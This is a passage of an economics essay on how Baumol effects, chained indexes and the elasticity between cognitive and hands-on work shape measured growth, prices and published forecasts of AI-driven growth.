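The formula is exact only for small changes, because the shares change as the quantities do. For larger changes, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses the Fisher formula, which draws its weights from two adjacent years, as BEA's *Chain-type indexes* explains. It calculates growth once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's, then takes the geometric average. The United States adopted this method in 1996, according to Whelan, an economist at the Federal Reserve. Until then it had valued every year's output at one base year's prices, and the rapid fall in computer prices had made the results depend heavily on the choice of base year. The IMF also prefers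 annual chaining, partly because replacing an old base year every five or ten years usually leads to large revisions of past growth.

The next example uses the CES function with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5. Cognitive output doubles every year and hands-on output stays constant.

| Year | Cognitive output | Cognitive share of spending | Total output | Growth | Output at first-year prices |
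|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 1.78 | 11% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 1.88 | 6% | 8.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 1.94 | 3% | 16.5 |

Each doubling of cognitive output cuts its price relative to hands-on work by three quarters. Twice the output at a quarter of the price earns half as much, so the cognitive share of spending keeps shrinking and each doubling adds less to growth than the last. The growth rates match those in the earlier economy of radios and repairs, although here no one changes jobs. At an elasticity of 2, the cognitive share would rise to 85 percent, and annual growth would rise from 46 to 77 percent.

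Output after five years is 1.9 times its starting level if the weights change continuously. The Fisher formula with yearly weights gives 2.04, a small error given how fast prices change. A common mistake is to multiply each year's growth by the share at the start of that year, which gives 2.8.

At first-year prices, output is 16.5 times its starting level, because a unit of cognitive work is still valued as highly as a unit of hands-on work. By year five, customers pay 1,024 times as much for a unit of hands-on work as for a unit of cognitive work. At fifth-year prices, the same economy has grown by only 3 percent. The first figure overstates growth, and the second understates it. Forecasts that value future AI output at today's prices make the first error, and can show a doubling of output as a sixteenfold increase.

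### Low growth in a transformed economy

In his 2025 essay, Coey argues that people draw the wrong conclusion from this arithmetic, because abundant output could make them far richer even as it slows growth. In his example, an economy makes only houses and code, in fixed proportions. Its growth slows, as in the earlier example of radios and repairs, because code becomes so abundant that it costs almost nothing. Someone who saw only the growth figures might think that little had changed.

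Part of this is clearly right, because a growth rate describes one year and the gains from earlier years remain when growth slows. In the table, growth in year five looks like that of a good year in an ordinary economy, although output has almost doubled since year zero.

In Coey's own example, output can only double before growth fades. Half of the workers build houses at the start and nearly all of them do at the end, so people finish with twice as many houses and twice as much usable code, however good the coders become. That is a large gain, but the result is much closer to what Coey has in mind if the elasticity is just below one, since the earlier ceiling at 0.9 was 42 times present output.

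In a note, Coey considers the objection that even if growth falls to zero, cumulative past growth should still show how much better off people are. He replies that this works only if tastes stay the same over time and preferences are homothetic, meaning that rich and poor households facing the same prices divide their spending in the same proportions. If both conditions hold and the agency measures quantities correctly, the chained index tracks living standards. People in the table's economy are then 1.9 times as well off, a figure that already includes the benefit of having 32 times as much cognitive output.

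Without these conditions, the measured gain can depend on the order of events. Suppose a household spends half its budget on cognitive products but would spend a fifth on them if its income doubled. Its income then doubles, and the price of cognitive products halves. If the price falls first, the fall has a weight of about one half and adds roughly 41 percent to measured consumption. If the income rises first, the weight is one fifth and the price fall adds about 15 percent. The household ends up with the same income, prices and purchases either way, so it is equally well off in both cases.

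Real preferences are probably not proportional, since Duernecker and colleagues found that American households spend a larger share on slow-growing services as they get richer. But this doesn't necessarily support Coey. If AI makes cognitive products cheap before households become rich, a chained index gives the price fall more weight than their later tastes would justify, so it could overstate the gain as judged by those later tastes.

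Coey also compares AI with Nordhaus's history of lighting, in which huge improvements hardly appear in GDP. Nordhaus measured the price of light itself rather than the prices of lamps and fuel. Improvements in lighting can have little effect on growth figures for two reasons. First, households spend a tiny share of their income on light, so further improvements get little weight, which is correct if one more lumen is worth little to them. Second, statisticians may record the price of a lamp but miss that it gives far more light than the old one, which makes the figures wrong. Nordhaus's example mainly illustrates the second problem, so it supports Coey's claim that GDP can miss a great improvement but doesn't show that shrinking spending shares are the cause.

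GDP leaves out some of the gains from AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) raises the possibility that AI-based medical research could add decades of healthy life, which might matter more to people than any effect of AI on output. GDP would include the price of the treatment, and perhaps the output from extra years of work, but not the value people place on living longer in good health.

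### What unlimited software would add

Computers are the best test so far of what happens when something useful becomes almost free. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that the share of American private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Businesses use far more computing than in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as one would expect if computing and other inputs are complements.

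Jones and Tonetti then ask how much output would rise if the tasks that software performs became infinitely productive and nothing else changed. At an elasticity of 0.5, this is the ceiling from the second section, which for a software share of 2 percent is 1/0.98, or 1.02 times present output. For a share s and any elasticity σ below one,

output after / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

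Jones therefore tells audiences that unlimited software would make the United States just 2 percent richer. The table gives the formula's results for other shares and elasticities.

| Share of GDP with unlimited output | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | × 1.005 | × 1.009 | × 1.02 | × 1.06 | × 1.20 |
| 33% (half of labour income) | × 1.11 | × 1.19 | × 1.5 | × 3.4 | × 38 |
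| 50% (half of all inputs) | × 1.19 | × 1.35 | × 2 | × 8 | × 512 |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row for cognitive labour and get a gain of about 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. Jones's published article gives 19 percent for replacing all cognitive labour, according to Conversable Economist. The figures are similar, but the article assumes that cognitive labour is half of all inputs rather than a third. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent only at an elasticity of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) criticises Jones for using. At 0.5, the same replacement would double output.

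The evidence for an elasticity well below one is fairly broad but imprecise. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates for capital and labour, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower still. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) finds an average elasticity of 0.49 between inputs across 174 American industries, with 86 percent of industries below one, but 14 percent of its estimates are zero or negative, which suggests a good deal of noise. Other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). None of these numbers measures substitution between cognitive and hands-on work.

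The history of computers' share of income fits a low elasticity less well than it first seems. Suppose the quantity of computing relative to everything else has grown 1,000-fold since the share was 4.3 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed set of tasks, the share would have fallen below 0.005 percent, but it fell only to 3 percent. Either the elasticity is about 0.95, in which case unlimited software would add some 45 percent to output, or computers have taken over so many new tasks that their share has held up. Jones and Tonetti believe the second explanation. They calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the American private sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth through 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

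Jones's 2 percent figure leaves out the main way software has made people richer, because it covers only the tasks that software already does. Unlimited software would surely also take over work that people do now, and each such task would add to the share s. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, credit software products and software research with half of the 2 percent annual growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. That is about 7 percent over seven years, several times what Jones's calculation allows for an infinite supply of software. The two results are compatible because Bontadini and colleagues count what businesses gained as they invested in more software and put it to new uses.

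The 2 percent share is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti base it on the publishing industries, which include software companies and made up less than 1.7 percent of GDP in 2021. That category also includes book and newspaper publishers, but it leaves out the programs that banks and car makers write for themselves. By a broader count, software-producing industries make up about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy, which would raise the gain to 6.4 percent at an elasticity of 0.5.

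Bayesian Investor also objects to the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so a tractor guided by satellite is another way to till the soil. This keeps the model simple, and they argue that when tasks are complements, adding a new one could reduce output by creating another weak link. The approach fits farming better than it fits a product such as a video game, which nobody needed before it existed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way of doing any task, alongside people and machines. He also questions the model's assumption that each task needs either a person or a machine. If a plumber and an AI system diagnose a fault together, better AI raises output in a task that the model would class as entirely human.

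Jones's calculation is therefore good evidence that making one product abundant can't make an economy infinitely rich while other products stay scarce. But 2 percent is almost certainly too low as a forecast of what cheap software will add.

### What happens to consumer prices

The Baumol effect determines relative price changes but not average inflation. A central bank that aims for 2 percent inflation can usually get close to it over several years, whatever happens to the price of software. Suppose cognitive products make up 20 percent of consumer spending and become 10 percent cheaper each year relative to everything else. With average inflation at 2 percent, their prices fall by about 6 percent a year and other prices rise by about 4 percent. With average inflation at zero, cognitive products' prices would fall by about 8 percent and other prices would rise by about 2 percent. News reports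 of fast-rising repair bills under the first policy and fast-falling software prices under the second could therefore describe the same relative change.

In the five-year example, keeping the average price level constant would require hands-on prices to rise by 78 percent in the first year, 44 percent in the second and 6 percent in the fifth. These increases shrink even though cognitive prices fall faster every year. Once hands-on work accounts for nearly all spending, its price largely determines the average and can't rise much faster than it. Slowing inflation in repairs and care would then not show that hands-on work had become less scarce.

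Weights matter as much for price indexes as they do for GDP. An index that kept the first year's basket would show prices rising 88 percent over the five years, although the cost of a given standard of living had not changed. Actual price changes are far smaller, but a consumer price index with old weights would still overstate inflation if people were spending less and less on the products that AI was making cheap.

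Much of the fall in the price of cognitive work won't appear directly in consumer prices, because businesses buy most of the output. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find that the price businesses pay for a given level of machine intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold (summarised in Taylor 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*). Open models cost about 90 percent less than comparable closed ones. If quotes, bookkeeping and legal advice make up 4 percent of a repair firm's costs and become 90 percent cheaper, a $300 repair can fall by about $11. After that one-time drop, the price of the repair again follows the plumber's wage. If the firm keeps the savings, the consumer price index doesn't fall and the gain appears as profit.

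### Better, free and home-made products

Falling prices are easy to miss when the product changes. If an AI subscription still costs $20 a month but does twice as much as last year, its price for a given amount of work has halved. A statistical agency that records no price change misses the doubling of output. If such subscriptions made up 1 percent of GDP, measured annual growth would be about 0.7 percentage points too low.

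American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality by estimating how much features such as speed and memory add to the price. The results are virtually the same as those from a carefully built traditional index, so there is little sign that the method exaggerates the fall in prices. Advice and analysis are harder to treat this way. A law firm may still charge $400 an hour after AI has cut the time for a contract from four hours to one. The contract then costs 75 percent less, but an index based on hourly rates would show no change. If the quicker contract is worse, an index based on the price per contract could overstate the fall.

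Hands-on services have measurement problems too. If a statistical agency measures a school's output by what the school spends on staff, the school's measured productivity can't rise, however much pupils learn. Part of the measured productivity gap between cognitive and hands-on work could then come from this method. The opposite error occurs when a care provider shortens its visits but charges the same for each, because the price of an hour's care rises while a price index based on visits shows no change.

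Free products have no weight in growth and price statistics because they have no price. If a household that paid an accountant $200 for a tax return switches to a free chatbot, it loses nothing, but the $200 leaves GDP. The household will probably spend the money on something else, which restores the total. The free tax return still goes uncounted unless statisticians treat it as the old service at a price of zero. Similarly, when a householder replaces a tap with help from an AI system instead of hiring a plumber, the plumber's bill leaves GDP and the householder's hour of work doesn't enter it.

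These errors are the best reason to expect official figures to understate what AI adds. Their size depends on how much people value the improvements, which is hard to observe when nobody pays for them.

### What central banks have modelled

A central bank can have a hard job even when average inflation is stable. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, models an economy in which AI affects only one of two sectors. That sector starts with 30 percent of spending and workers. In the model, prices adjust slowly and wages can't fall at first, so a drop in demand for workers causes unemployment.

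They compare two changes that would raise the AI sector's output equally at full employment. In the first, which they call augmentation, workers become 3 percent more productive. The sector's costs fall, but prices fall by less because firms are slow to change them, so customers don't buy enough extra output to keep all the workers busy, and some lose their jobs. In the second, automation, the share of tasks that capital can do rises from 30 to 34 percent, which displaces workers directly.

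The central bank can bring the jobs back by cutting interest rates, but lower rates raise spending everywhere, and prices go up in the other sector because it has no spare workers. Restoring full employment takes a rate cut of 1.48 percentage points after augmentation and 3.34 points after automation. These numbers depend on the assumed size of the changes and are not forecasts for Canada.

After augmentation, falling prices in the AI sector partly offset rising prices in the other sector when inflation is averaged across the two. When Brault and colleagues raise the AI sector's share of spending to 70 percent, the central bank can reach full employment with average inflation at or slightly below zero. The required rate cut is as large as before, and prices in the other sector still rise. A central bank that looked only at average inflation would conclude that AI was causing less disruption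 as it spread.

Automation instead raises the AI sector's prices, because each sector has a fixed stock of capital. When every firm tries to replace workers with machines at once, the cost of using machines goes up. Brault and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not hold if capital can expand. For AI, it probably doesn't hold for long, since the supply of computing has been growing quickly and the price of AI output has fallen a thousandfold. Offsetting price changes could then hide the disruption from automation as well.

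If workers can move freely between sectors, the required rate cuts shrink to 0.44 and 1.05 points, because displaced workers fill the other sector's vacancies and hold down its prices. Augmentation is harder to deal with when the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' products is 0.5. A rate cut then raises prices in the unaffected sector and customers spend a larger share of their money there, so less of the stimulus reaches the workers who have lost their jobs.

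Brault and colleagues also describe other models in which AI or automation affects inflation. In one by Fornaro and Wolf, automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who spend less of it, and the economy can fall into a slump. Basso and Rachedi find that where firms use more robots, inflation in services and other products that don't face foreign competition responds 15 to 17 percent less to unemployment. They attribute this to workers bargaining less hard because they fear being replaced. Inflation might then stay low in a tight labour market even if hands-on workers were scarce.

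Lower interest rates can also delay the adjustment. After automation, the AI sector permanently needs fewer people, and some of its workers would be more productive elsewhere. If a central bank keeps them in their old jobs for a few more years, it avoids unemployment but prolongs the shortage of workers in the trades, which keeps repair prices higher.

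## What hands-on bottlenecks do to forecasts of AI-driven growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.07 percentage points a year to total growth of more than 30 percent a year. Most forecasters now expect AI to do much more cognitive work. They disagree about how much the tasks AI can't do, many of them hands-on, will slow the rest of the economy, and about how long AI will remain unable to do them.

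### How a few slow tasks limit output

Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in their 2019 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They wrote that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than by what we are good at. In their model, output requires many complementary tasks. Machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the rest. Neither gets better at any given task, so AI contributes by raising β.

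Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and that one unit of capital K or labour L can do one unit of any task assigned to it. If capital and labour are each spread evenly over their own tasks, output is

Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L).

With one unit of labour and half of the tasks automated, increasing capital from 10 to 1,000 units raises output only from 3.6 to 4.0. Raising the automated share to 90 percent then increases output to 93, because all the workers can concentrate on the remaining tenth of the tasks. Even unlimited capital could raise output to no more than 4 with half of the tasks automated, 100 with 90 percent and 10,000 with 99 percent. Adding machines to tasks they already do therefore soon raises output very little, and large gains come from automating more tasks.

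Research also consists of tasks, and if AI automates them, higher output funds more research, which raises output again. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of the 2019 paper, growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both production and research, but bottlenecks may prevent that. Explosive growth usually means more than 30 percent a year, though in some models it means that income becomes infinite by a particular date.

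### How automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti extend this model by letting machines and people improve at different rates on each task. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper. At the moment of the switch, both cost the same, so switching adds nothing to productivity by itself. The gain comes later. Suppose a task costs $100 either way at the switch, and machines then improve 3.6 percent a year faster than people. After 20 years the machine does for $49 what would still cost $100 by hand. In their accounting,

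productivity growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement).

Baseline growth is what the economy would get if machines improved only as fast as people. Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines did in each decade to separate baseline growth from the rest, but nobody had collected such data. They had ChatGPT's Deep Research list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each task had been automated. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so businesses automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

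1. Labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. At their elasticity of 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks explains 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points, of that growth.
3. The baseline is therefore at most −0.1 percent a year. People doing a given task without better machines hardly improved. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a graduate without a computer is at writing essays today than in 1950, and they suspect that the answer is not much.
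4. Productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percent a year faster than people.

This is why freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated 87 percent of productivity growth. Machines would have kept improving at the one-third of tasks they already did. But as those tasks became cheap, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42 percent, and so would the second term in the formula. Productivity growth would have lost about 1.0 of its 1.2 points. Over the shorter period since 1987, a freeze would have reduced productivity growth by 57 percent in the car industry and 50 percent in retail.

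The calculation depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If businesses automated tasks at only half the estimated rate, the limit on baseline growth rises to 1.1 percent and machines' minimum lead shrinks to 0.1 percentage points. The data would then no longer show that automation caused most of the growth. The result also depends on the elasticity. Freezing automation eliminates 57 percent of productivity growth at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134 percent at 0.5, so in the second case productivity would have fallen.

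Jones and Tonetti also assume that businesses first automate the tasks with above-average labour costs. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks people find hard tend to suit machines. Those tasks also take people many hours, so their labour costs are high. As the first section noted, nobody has tested the paradox fairly.

### Two futures from one model

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas that improves both machines and people. Part of output pays for research, so automation raises output, which produces more ideas and more automation. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they run the model with two sets of starting values, both with an elasticity of 0.3. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and in the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry.

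| | Like private business since 1950 | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual outcome | 19% a year | infinite income around 2060, if machines can do every task |

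In the private-business case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at its present rate. Whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 percent of them forever makes no visible difference in this case for 75 years, but in the computer-industry case it determines whether income explodes before 2060.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. With x for the yearly rate at which businesses automate the remaining tasks, σ for the elasticity, 0.5 percent for people's own improvement and 3 percent for present growth in total output,

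Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%.

Growth explodes if Φ is above one. It is about 2 in the computer-industry case and just below one in the private-business case. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same approximation gives 1.3 for private business, so changing the elasticity well within the range of published estimates turns slow acceleration into an eventual explosion. The 19 percent figure is equally sensitive to Φ. It comes from a Φ of 0.95 and would fall to 9 percent at 0.90. The slow start is more robust, since the explosion takes about 40 years even with a Φ of 2.

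History gives some support to the private-business case. Conversable Economist recounts that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. In a talk in May 2026, Jones raised the possibility that those inventions only kept growth from slowing and that AI may do the same for a while. None of them could take over most cognitive tasks, though, so 150 years of steady growth is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems. A weakness of the computer-industry case is that it starts with growth at twice the long-run average, so it describes an economy that has already sped up.

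The forecasts in Jones and Tonetti's paper change with every version, and commentators often mix them. Coey's remark that economists expect output to be 4 percent higher by 2040 comes from the January 2026 draft. In a later version, which Bayesian Investor quotes, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fast case, even though the elasticity is lower, at 0.2. Other assumptions, especially how fast machines improve, can evidently outweigh a change in the elasticity.

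### Why growth in Epoch AI's model is so much faster

Epoch AI's GATE model also treats tasks as complements, but its growth figures are far higher. The model links investment in chips and research to the share of tasks that AI can do, and then to output. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do just 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They conclude that Baumol effects restrain growth less than they had expected.

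Several features of the model produce this result. GATE's default elasticity is about 0.61, twice that of Jones and Tonetti. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that the model also lets displaced workers move immediately into tasks AI can't do. The next table uses GATE's equations to show how much each choice matters. It gives the total amount of labour tasks the economy can perform, compared with before automation, if AI supplies unlimited work in the automated tasks.

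| Tasks automated | Elasticity 0.3, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.3, everyone moves | Elasticity 0.61, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.61, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | × 1.2 | × 1.7 | × 1.7 | × 2.5 |
| 50% | × 1.3 | × 2.7 | × 2.9 | × 5.8 |
| 95% | × 3.6 | × 72 | × 100 | × 2,000 |

At 30 percent automation, either raising the elasticity or letting workers move would alone increase the gain from 17 percent to roughly 70 percent. Doing both increases it to almost 150 percent. Output rises by that much only if investment in buildings and equipment keeps up, and limited land or natural resources may hold it back further.

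The annual growth rate implied by a rise to 2.5 times the starting level depends on how long the rise takes. Over five years, the rate is 20 percent, but over 30 years it is only 3 percent. In GATE's default run, growth surges within the first five years because investment is enormous. The model has a single planner who can foresee how AI will develop and maximises the value of people's consumption over time. This planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. The reasoning is that the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, so it is worth paying a great deal to automate their work sooner.

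Real investors have spent far less. When Potlogea and Ho wrote, the largest commitment was about $500 billion over several years. They suggest the world may be investing too little, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. A flaw in the model seems at least as likely as underinvestment. They consider the default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

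They therefore added three restraints. AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors fear that AI may never do more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers can't change tasks at all. With all three, growth is still 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. But the first two restraints together cut AI investment in 2025 only to about 15 percent of world output, so the version with all three probably also assumes far more spending than actually happened.

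GATE doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks. It ranks tasks by how much computing AI needs to learn them, and it leaves out the work of building robots. This omission matters less for the result at 30 percent, because AI could reach that point without robots. Barnett's count put 34 percent of American job tasks within reach of a remote worker. But at 34 percent, the ceiling in the last column of the table is only 2.9. Once AI was doing all the cognitive tasks, growth would slow sharply until robots could take over the manual ones. GATE's smooth ranking of tasks leaves out this slowdown.

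Potlogea and Ho are right that a modest share of automated tasks can add a lot to output, even when tasks are complements. But their high growth rates result from how fast the simulated economy reaches that higher output, and this speed is weak evidence of how strongly hands-on work will hold back a real economy.

The economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of bottlenecks in a review that Epoch AI published, and he recommended the paper for a journal. His main criticism was that the model's elasticity never changes. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, so people and AI could stop being complements in some tasks. He thought many of the model's broad predictions might not hold if the elasticity changed over time or differed across the economy. He also noted that the model leaves out new tasks, and that its use of a single planner makes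 it hard to study taxes and subsidies.

Golub also questioned the idea of a growing stock of "digital workers." Companies can switch copies of an AI system on and off as needed, so software, ideas and chips are what accumulate. This is partly a matter of wording, but it affects forecasts of hands-on work, because a digital worker that can fix a boiler needs a robot body as well as a chip, and companies have to build each body individually.

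Other critics, according to Potlogea and Ho, think GATE's forecasts are too cautious. The model leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, and it can't represent AI systems rapidly improving their own software while computing power stays the same.

### How soon machines could do the remaining tasks

In his reply to Jones and Tonetti, Coey argues that their model leaves out the incentive to work on bottlenecks, because it has a single stock of ideas that improves every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, if home care and electrical work became the main limit on growth, companies would direct research at them. This objection is strong in principle, but directed research can only speed up the steps that consist of research. In the earlier example, making robotics research ten times faster reduced a 15-year wait for capable, plentiful robots to 8.7 years.

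Coey also points out that Jones and Tonetti assume AI won't change how research works. In their model, new ideas become much harder to find as old ones accumulate, which they represent with a parameter of −2. If AI raised that parameter to −1 by making earlier work easier to search and combine, Φ in the private-business case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. That would probably still take decades, given how long it takes when Φ is 2. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

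Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a model with several kinds of research that feed into one another. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI automates all software research and 5 percent of research or production tasks elsewhere, which leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI automates tasks fast enough. But the main dispute is about how fast AI can automate the rest of the economy. Output can't grow without limit unless factories, power plants and machines multiply too, and a large American factory currently takes about two years to build.

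Bayesian Investor accepts Jones and Tonetti's framework but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, so the forecast depends mainly on when robots can do general work as well as a typical person. He expects this around 2030, whereas he thinks the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two cases implies the 2040s or later. The tasks Jones and Tonetti think people may keep for decades are mostly hands-on, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. He predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that are necessary for growth.

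He argues that AI is now general enough for robots to learn most tasks with more data and computing, leaving ordinary hardware engineering as the main obstacle. He also expects the rapid gains on cognitive benchmarks to extend to physical tasks. The evidence on robots supports the direction of this forecast better than its date. In Figure's trials, robots still often failed at simple chores. Even if robots had the necessary skills in 2030, companies would need several more years to make enough of them.

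*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which supports part of his case, models machines that improve as they collect data, with diminishing returns. When tasks are complements, the share of tasks that machines do keeps rising and approaches 100 percent. Machines get better at the next task to be automated about as fast as at those they already do, so the spread of automation outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income grows. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks therefore doesn't guarantee that people will keep the bottleneck tasks. But the result describes a distant limit and doesn't show when the economy would get close to it.

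The last bottleneck on growth may be oversight of AI rather than hands-on work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will ultimately depend on people checking what AI has done. Even if AI carries out 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent of oversight would prevent a singularity, though it would still allow a great deal of growth. If oversight accounts for 1 percent of costs now and everything else becomes unlimited, output can rise about sevenfold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and a hundredfold at 0.5, even if nobody moves into oversight. In such an economy, inspectors and auditors might benefit from the Baumol effect more than plumbers would.

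### What economists and forecasters expect

The best-known low estimate, now mainly of historical interest, is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 calculation that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. According to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), he considered most of the tasks then exposed to AI either low in value or too hard to automate reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel responded with a range of 0.5 to 1.3 points, using different assumptions about adoption and how many tasks would be profitable to automate.

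Acemoglu's figure may have been reasonable for the AI of its time, but scores on the Remote Labor Index show how much better AI agents have since become at freelance work. His method also doesn't account for machines continually taking on new tasks, which Jones and Tonetti consider the main source of past growth.

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Every group's median forecast was American growth of 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasters typically expected 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

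The survey also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. In this scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave the scenario a 14 percent chance, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. If it did happen, they expected growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050.

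A lack of capable robots can't explain that modest figure, because the scenario includes them. The survey included a reminder that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integrating AI could delay its use. Economists also mentioned infrastructure and slow adoption when explaining their general forecasts. They apparently see institutions and physical investment, rather than hands-on skill, as the weak links. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it will arrive. Bayesian Investor's dispute with Jones and Tonetti is unusual because it is almost entirely about dates.

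A more recent panel gave higher figures. Forecasters surveyed in June and July 2026 expected rapid AI progress to raise growth in advanced economies to 5 percent in 2050, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach at least 10 percent. The two panels had different members and were asked about different countries, so the higher figures don't show that anyone has changed their mind.

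Panels like these show what informed people consider plausible, but they don't test the reasoning behind the numbers. Someone who expects 3.5 percent growth with robots that can work anywhere should be able to name what would stop people from using them. A delay of a few years is easy to defend, but one that lasts until 2050 needs a more specific explanation, such as an energy shortage or laws that reserve work for people.

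### Comparing the forecasts

| Forecast | Elasticity between tasks | Hands-on tasks | Speed of automation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Matters little for so small a change | Mostly beyond AI's reach | Slow, over ten years | +0.07 points a year |
| Barnett, 2025 | 0.5 or 10, between remote and in-person work | Stay with people | 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work | Output × 2 to more than × 10 in total |
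| Jones and Tonetti, like private business | 0.3 | Not separated | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year at first | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, like computers | 0.3 | Not separated | About 4% of remaining tasks a year at first | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| *GATE*, default | 0.61 | Not separated, no robots | Very fast, with $25 trillion invested in 2025 | Over 20% at 30% of tasks |
| Potlogea and Ho, with three restraints | 0.61 | Not separated, no robots | Somewhat slower | 12% at 40% of tasks |
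| Bayesian Investor | Irrelevant once people are not the weak link | Robots match people around 2030 | Very fast after 2030 | At least 30% by 2040 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid AI | None stated | Robots able to work anywhere by 2030 | Capable by 2030, adoption left open | 3.5% by 2050 |

The two forecasts from Jones and Tonetti use the same elasticity but have very different results, so the elasticity alone can't explain the difference between slow and explosive growth. The elasticity determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back output. They hold it back until machines take them over, which for hands-on work means until capable robots become plentiful.

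These questions help in judging a new forecast:

- Is the number a growth rate or a one-off rise in output? If it is a rise, over how many years does it happen?
- Which things does the elasticity describe? An estimate for capital and labour doesn't directly apply to cognitive and hands-on work.
- By what date do robots do hands-on tasks, and who has built them by then? A forecast that has AI doing much more than a third of all tasks needs an answer.
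- What do displaced workers do, and do they have the equipment to do it?
- How does the assumed investment compare with what companies are actually spending?
- Does AI speed up research, and which later steps, such as testing and construction, still take as long as before?
- Does the forecast value future AI output at today's prices? If so, it exaggerates growth.

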